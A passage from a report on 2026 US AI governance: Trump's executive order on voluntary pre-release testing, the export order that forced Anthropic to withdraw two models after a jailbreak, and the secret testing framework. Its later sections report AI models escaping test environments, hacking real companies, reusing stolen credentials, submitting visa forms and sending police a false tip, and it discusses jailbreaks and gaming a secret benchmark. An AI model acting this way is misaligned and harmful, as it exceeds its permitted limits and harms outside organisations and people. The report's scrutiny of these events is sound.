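Sacks had left his White House post in late March but still had influence there. He attended briefings on the order in the week of the planned signing and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then called Trump and, according to press accounts, argued that companies were already cooperating and that a federal review could slow them down and help China. He also feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

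The point about existing cooperation is fairly weak, because an order that formalised what companies already did would add little burden. A long review would put a developer at a disadvantage, since it would release its model later than a rival that didn't wait for the government. The worry about a future mandate is stronger still, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who supported the order, concede it in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They reply that without an order, officials will still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that change from case to case. The treatment of Mythos supports their argument, because the White House was already limiting access to one company's product with no settled procedure.

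### The cancelled draft and the signed order

The White House called off the ceremony on 21 May, about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and cited America's lead over China. Axios reported that Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied influencing the decision and wrote on X that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Some reports said the ceremony was cancelled because the most senior chief executives could not attend. Trump probably needed little persuading. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers" wanted, a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

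Trump signed the revised order in private on 2 June. The May draft, which Gizmodo had published in full, was not mandatory. Its clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing matches the signed text on the White House website word for word. Axios's source credits Sacks with securing a voluntary framework, and Sacks and Baasch with pushing for the licensing clause. If that is right, they won both points before 21 May, so neither resulted from the cancellation.

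The maximum length of the review did change, falling from 90 days to 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six counted as covered frontier models and stayed for the full period, the government would have about six models under review at any time with a 90-day limit, and about two with a 30-day limit. The cut made the queue more manageable, but it left testers a third of the time to examine each model. It may also have eased companies' worry that they could not share a model with allied governments while American officials were testing it.

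The Commerce Department, which had hoped to stay in charge, gained only a consulting role. The draft required the lead agencies to consult the director of NIST, which is part of the department. The signed order requires them to consult the Secretary of Commerce "through" that director. The same people may do the work, but Lutnick now has a formal place in the process. The NSA and the Treasury kept the roles they had in the draft, and the order does not mention CAISI.

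Trump's final order also doesn't explain what the government should do if it finds that a model is dangerous. The draft had the same gap, which *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) had raised.

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works for BGR, thought the industry had gained little from the delay. He wrote that Sacks had perhaps prevailed on timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document (BGR, 2026).

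### Did Mythos reverse US policy?

A comparison with Biden's order shows how far Trump moved back towards the policy he had repealed.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results | None, though they may offer models for up to 30 days |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ training operations, until the Commerce Department set other conditions | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
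| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, evasion of human control | Cyber attacks |
| Main bodies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Power to compel developers | Defense Production Act | None |

Many observers saw a reversal. Cameron called the order a "fundamental shift", and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reported that powerful models had prompted the White House "to reverse course". A more detailed analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), considers the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI and stresses that classified government review stayed in the order despite lobbying. That review is more direct than anything in section 4.2 of Biden's order, under which officials read developers' reports.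 But the firm goes too far when it writes that the order puts the government into the development process for the first time, since CAISI had already evaluated unreleased models.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues nearly the opposite, that Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. Sharing models remains voluntary, and most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test theirs, so the order largely extends an existing practice to more agencies. Its opening sentence credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

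The administration also presents the order as a continuation of its earlier policy. The White House fact sheet places the order in a series of actions that began with the repeal of Biden's policies, and contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". This is weak evidence of continuity, because an administration that had changed its mind would have good reason to deny it. The Action Plan is better evidence, because officials wrote its passages on testing frontier models nine months before Mythos.

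CSIS is right about developers' obligations to the government. Trump removed a mandatory reporting requirement in 2025 and did not restore it in 2026, so Executive Order 14409 required less of developers than Biden's order had. Mythos had more effect inside the government. The NSA and the Treasury took on work that the Commerce Department might have expected to lead, and a classified threshold based only on cyber abilities is hard to explain without Mythos. Trump had also come to accept that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations", though his response was mild.

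The response may not stay mild. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify consequences for companies that stay out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives to join. Critics quoted in Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) disagree about whether the order is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, and dismissed the voluntary label as a fiction.

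The clause against licensing protects developers less than it seems to. Section 3(c) only stops officials from using section 3 as authority to require a licence. Congress could still require one, and a later president could replace the order, which is what Sacks feared. Section 5 also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed, the government used an export order to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

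## Why did the United States order Anthropic to withdraw two models, and why did it relent?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreigners, and the company switched them off for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

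### Eighteen days

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the jailbreak with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in several calls with the administration that the jailbreak was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

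Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm on Friday. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners on its own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

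Talks followed almost daily. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. The permission covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

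Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Its safety depended on who could use it, and Commerce could settle that with a list of approved users. Concern about who had access may also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since the jailbreak involved Fable 5. Semafor reports that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company.

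### The legal machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can publish a list of items that need a licence, but it can act faster by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that particular exports now need a licence, without having to publish a draft or invite comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before a broader public rule.

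Lutnick cited two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power.

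The order also relied on the "deemed export" rule. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in California, for example, would count as exporting them to India. This is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco.

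The provisions were a poor fit for so broad an order. Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered all foreign persons, whatever their nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreign person. The emerging-technology provision has its own process of interagency review and public notice. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not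 require one.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

When someone abroad uses Fable 5, their question travels to a server and an answer comes back, but the model stays on the server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, or any access to it.

The weights are the clearest case, because anyone with them and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only some of Anthropic's employees.

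A more creative theory is that the models' outputs are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help produce.

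The remaining question is whether access to a model counts as a release of technology, as an order this broad requires. The Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that it does by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access would then transfer some of the model's abilities. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation.

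But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In a 2016 rule, it said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. Distillation is laborious in a similar way. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so the bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions.

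The critics have the stronger argument, but no court has ruled on the dispute, so Commerce could use the same theory again. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the restrictions ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Was the danger serious?

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to the abilities of a cyber weapon was serious by definition, and that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate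 Mythos as such a weapon. An administration official told Axios that the government treated Anthropic differently because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Kessler later denied that the order was based on Jassy's call. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the software flaws it exposed were minor. It added that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present, so recalling every model with a flaw of this kind would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government had tested Fable 5 before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open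 letter supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic has the stronger evidence on the Amazon report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including some from other developers, and found that they could produce the same results. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it also writes that CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's assessment could have justified the order.

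The possibility of a universal jailbreak gave the government a better reason to worry than the one it stated. On the day of the launch, Xander Davies of Britain's AISI wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards such a jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. SiliconANGLE, which quotes Davies in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), could not establish whether this work had influenced the order. A universal jailbreak could have given the public Mythos-level hacking abilities. In that case, the fact that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results would not have been a defence. Anthropic said that no tester had yet completed a universal jailbreak.

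Anthropic agreed that the government should have the power to stop an unsafe release. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block models that failed, with protection against political favouritism. In its statement on the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the order met none of these standards.

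### The Pentagon dispute

Some people suspected the order was a punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", and in March he did so under two laws. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result.

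Because Hegseth used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found no retaliation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges thought that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users requested. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department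 of War* (Krumins, 2026).

Neither court considered the June export order. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, thought the order suspicious because the administration had been willing to weaken export controls elsewhere and was openly hostile to Anthropic. Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied any connection, writing that the administration valued Anthropic's technology and thought the problem easy to solve.

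Revenge is unproven as a motive. Hegseth's remark shows that he enjoyed the order, but not that he caused it. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and Commerce lifted the restrictions in under three weeks. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners on 26 June at the government's request, although by then officials had good reason to want to look even-handed. It is still quite possible that officials would have given more than 90 minutes to a company they trusted.

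### Why Commerce relented

Anthropic fixed the reported flaw by training a new safeguard that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. If the flaw was as minor as the company maintains, the fix can't have improved safety much, and Commerce's other gains probably mattered more.

Those gains were promises about the future. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech, lists three commitments in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity to the government. In its announcement, Anthropic went further, offering officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government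 testing.

Commerce was also under pressure to settle. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could reduce confidence in the whole American AI industry, and by late June the department faced a lawsuit, questions from both parties in Congress and complaints from allies. Nothing public shows how much weight Lutnick gave to each of these pressures.

He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could therefore be penalised for breaking its commitments, although no statute created them and their specific terms are secret. The settlement did not bind any other developer.

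### The costs of improvising

The Commerce Department acted about a day after Jassy's warning. Few legislatures could act that quickly, and in a real emergency a day might matter a great deal. But the detailed review of Amazon's evidence took place after the shutdown, while customers went without the model. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

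The letter was private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, so at first outsiders could not judge the order and lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's analysis pointed to powers over weapons of mass destruction, but Lutnick had not used them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could make developers less open with the government. This would do serious harm, since officials depend on developers for much of what they know about new models.

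The order gave allies no special treatment, even though Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable 5. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. Its worldwide scope supports his view, though a European hospital would have lost the model whatever the intent. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as he thinks happened with satellites and encryption.

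The lack of a published standard is the hardest problem to excuse, because a government can set criteria even for a power it uses quickly and in secret. The four House members asked what evidence Commerce had required and whether it had judged other models by the same test. Spencer Fane notes that the final letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Since no developer can promise perfect safeguards, each needs to know how serious a jailbreak must be before the government will act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a severity scale, which would score a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The scale would be voluntary, and Commerce could ignore it.

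At the July hearing, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409.

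## How does US pre-release testing work, and how voluntary is it?

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets out the voluntary route that Kessler mentioned. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build the classified cyber test and design the framework for early access. The White House says the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline. It had not published the framework by mid-October, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed by officials or companies.

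### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American company has nearly finished Heron, an imaginary model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Heron is a closed model, meaning the company does not release the weights. The company plans to give access to a few partner organisations on 1 November and to the public some weeks later.

The company first needs to know whether Heron is a covered frontier model. It can't work this out alone because the threshold is classified, and under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". So the company approaches the government while Heron is still in development.

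Officials then test Heron on the classified benchmark, which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for. Outsiders don't know what tasks it contains, but AISI's simulated networks are probably a fair guide to the kind of thing it measures. The NSA's director decides whether Heron is above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The process would end here if Heron were below the threshold, but in this example it is above.

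The company can now give the government access to Heron for up to 30 days before the partners get it, starting as early as 2 October. The order counts those days back from the release to "other trusted partners", although press reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release, which can come much later.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), submitted models should stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several agencies will take part in the review. The framework also limits employees' access during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the company would have to cut back its own use of Heron while its engineers were preparing the launch. If the limit covers only the government's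 copy, the burden is much lighter.

The company and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The order says that early access should strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere it gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might use covered models. The trusted partners would look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers had anything as good as Heron. The order doesn't say who has the final decision when the company and the government disagree about a partner.

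Finally, the company releases Heron to the public. No official has to approve the launch, and the order sets no pass mark. If the testers are worried, they can ask for a delay or better safeguards, but the company can refuse unless another law applies. In June, the Commerce Department found one that did. Section 5 says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so the company could not rely on it in court if officials kept Heron for longer than 30 days.

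### What officials showed the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with a larger group at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present, and Nolan adds Google. The companies agreed to the arrangement, though even the largest had reportedly not seen the final version's details before that day.

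The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk. Axios's sources said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, rather than early versions. In mid-August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was still finalising what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

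The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is hard to defend on security grounds, because an open model, unlike a closed one, can't be withdrawn once people have copies. Competition with China is the likelier reason. Several leading open models are Chinese, and their developers would not have volunteered for an American review anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two of them in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials told the companies they might add open models later, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

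### Why the framework is secret, and who objected

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Mitchell's sources gave better reasons for not sharing the framework widely: national security, and that the document was still changing.

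National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, since a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to stay just under the threshold, but a poor reason to hide how companies apply or how officials choose partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the same distinction, telling Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The fact that the document was changing is also a weak reason to withhold it, because agencies often publish drafts and revise them later.

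Smaller developers and makers of open models told Nolan they worried that customors might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some could not tell whether they were allowed to submit a model. Others saw an advantage in being left out, because companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger than their complaint about exclusion, since a company can't decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government was hiding the criteria, the trusted partners and even the list of companies it had invited.

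Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. Allied governments also did not know whether they could be trusted partners, because the companies' accounts left this unclear. Axios asked the European Union and Britain for comment for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but the European Union declined and Britain did not reply.

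People outside government have tried to get the document released. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request. On 9 September, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Officials have also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews under the older testing programme while agencies put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

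This secrecy makes it hard to say which models have gone through the process. Forlini names four that the government worked on before August: Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. No developer appears to have announced a review under the finished framework, but developers don't have to announce reviews, so there may have been several. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way, so the earlier cases are a reasonable guide to how it works.

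### What a hacking test leaves out

A model could be very good at helping someone make a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold, because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. The framework's reported phrase "national security risks" is broad enough to include biology, but the designation under the order depends on the benchmark. CAISI's separate agreements, which are also voluntary, cover biological and chemical dangers.

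Loss of control is a bigger gap, partly because of when the tests take place. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models, including one that was unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such accidents can happen while a company is still doing its own testing, so a government review of nearly finished models would come too late to prevent them. Limits on staff access might help a little, but only during the final 30 days. In June, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) had already described the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than on wider AI safety concerns.

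### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration responded to the summer's accidents with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign.

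Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
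2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

On paper, the accord covers more than the government's own test, since it includes biology and applies during training. The accord's layers of checks resemble financial audits at large companies, where an outside auditor also reports to a committee of the board. But financial auditors work to detailed standards, and a company that publishes false accounts can face prosecution. The accord's signatories have only agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so for now an auditor has little to measure a company against. Reports from the accord's audits go to the board, and the public might never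 hear about a bad one.

The accord imposes no penalties or regulatory requirements. Trump compared it to "a constitution" but told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does mention that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories and their allies already disagreed about this. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if the matter were settled.

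### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Five days later, on 4 October, he announced a smaller group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Its heads are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, is not among the listed members.

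Trump said the Force would coordinate the government's work so that America leads in AI. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that he did not say what powers it would have. An announcement on social media can't give it power over private companies.

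The Force's members do have powers in their own jobs. Bessent's department helps run the testing process. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might conceivably sue a signatory that advertised its audits under the accord without carrying them out. But the FTC would be using an old law, and the Force would add nothing except perhaps some coordination.

### Can a developer say no?

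US pre-release testing is voluntary on paper. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and neither it nor the accord sets a penalty for staying out. Many observers think this means little in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the programme "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view by late June.

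Their best evidence is the delayed release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The general release came on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". OpenAI clearly did not want the delay, but it accepted one without a legal order. It may have feared an order like the one against Anthropic, or it may have thought the request reasonable.

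Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, so Commerce was not punishing it for staying out of the programme, and taking part did not protect it. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how voluntary testing is. But Kessler's remark about the "tools" at his bureau's disposal was close to an open threat.

A refusal by a large developer would best show whether testing is voluntary, but the Center for American Progress does not name one. The lack of refusals doesn't prove coercion, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing in 2024, long before anyone threatened them, and both favoured a voluntary system. They would probably have allowed testing without threats, but it is much less clear that either would have let officials influence a launch date.

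Early access for testing is still fairly voluntary, but a leading closed developer would find it hard to refuse a request to delay a launch. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by TechCentral.ie that the framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, because the United States has no predictable process set out in law. Under a formal licence, they would at least know what standard to meet and how to appeal.

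Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no statute behind it. The courts could help a company only if officials issued a formal order and the company was willing to sue. OpenAI waited 13 days to release GPT-5.6 widely, and few companies would sue the government over a delay that short.

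## Have AI incidents led governments to require reporting?

On 9 October 2026, the White House told AI companies that reporting incidents involving their models was "not optional". Over the previous three months, four of the largest developers had admitted that their models got into real outside systems during tests, and Anthropic had just disclosed a series of unwanted actions on government websites. But the White House named no law requiring companies to report and no penalty for failing to do so. Several laws in California, the European Union and elsewhere do require reporting, but all of these laws predate the incidents.

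### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, the victim, published the first notice on 16 July, disclosing that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and service credentials, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July, and by the end of the month OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first reported. They included customers of other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

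OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest dating from April. It told its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. In each case the company had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected.

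Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

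On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company's first search had missed the case, but it found it in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Britain's AISI had reported a separate case in August, involving Mythos 5, which isn't one of these four.

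Meta had also disclosed a testing incident by early August, according to Mascellino, and CNN reported that Meta's model had hacked another company. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known case involving Google's AI.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder behaviour. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

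Two of the agencies soon became known. A State Department official said that an Anthropic model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form. The department processed none of them and learned about them from Anthropic on 8 October. Claude Haiku 4.5 had also sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder.

### What the disclosures reveal about reporting

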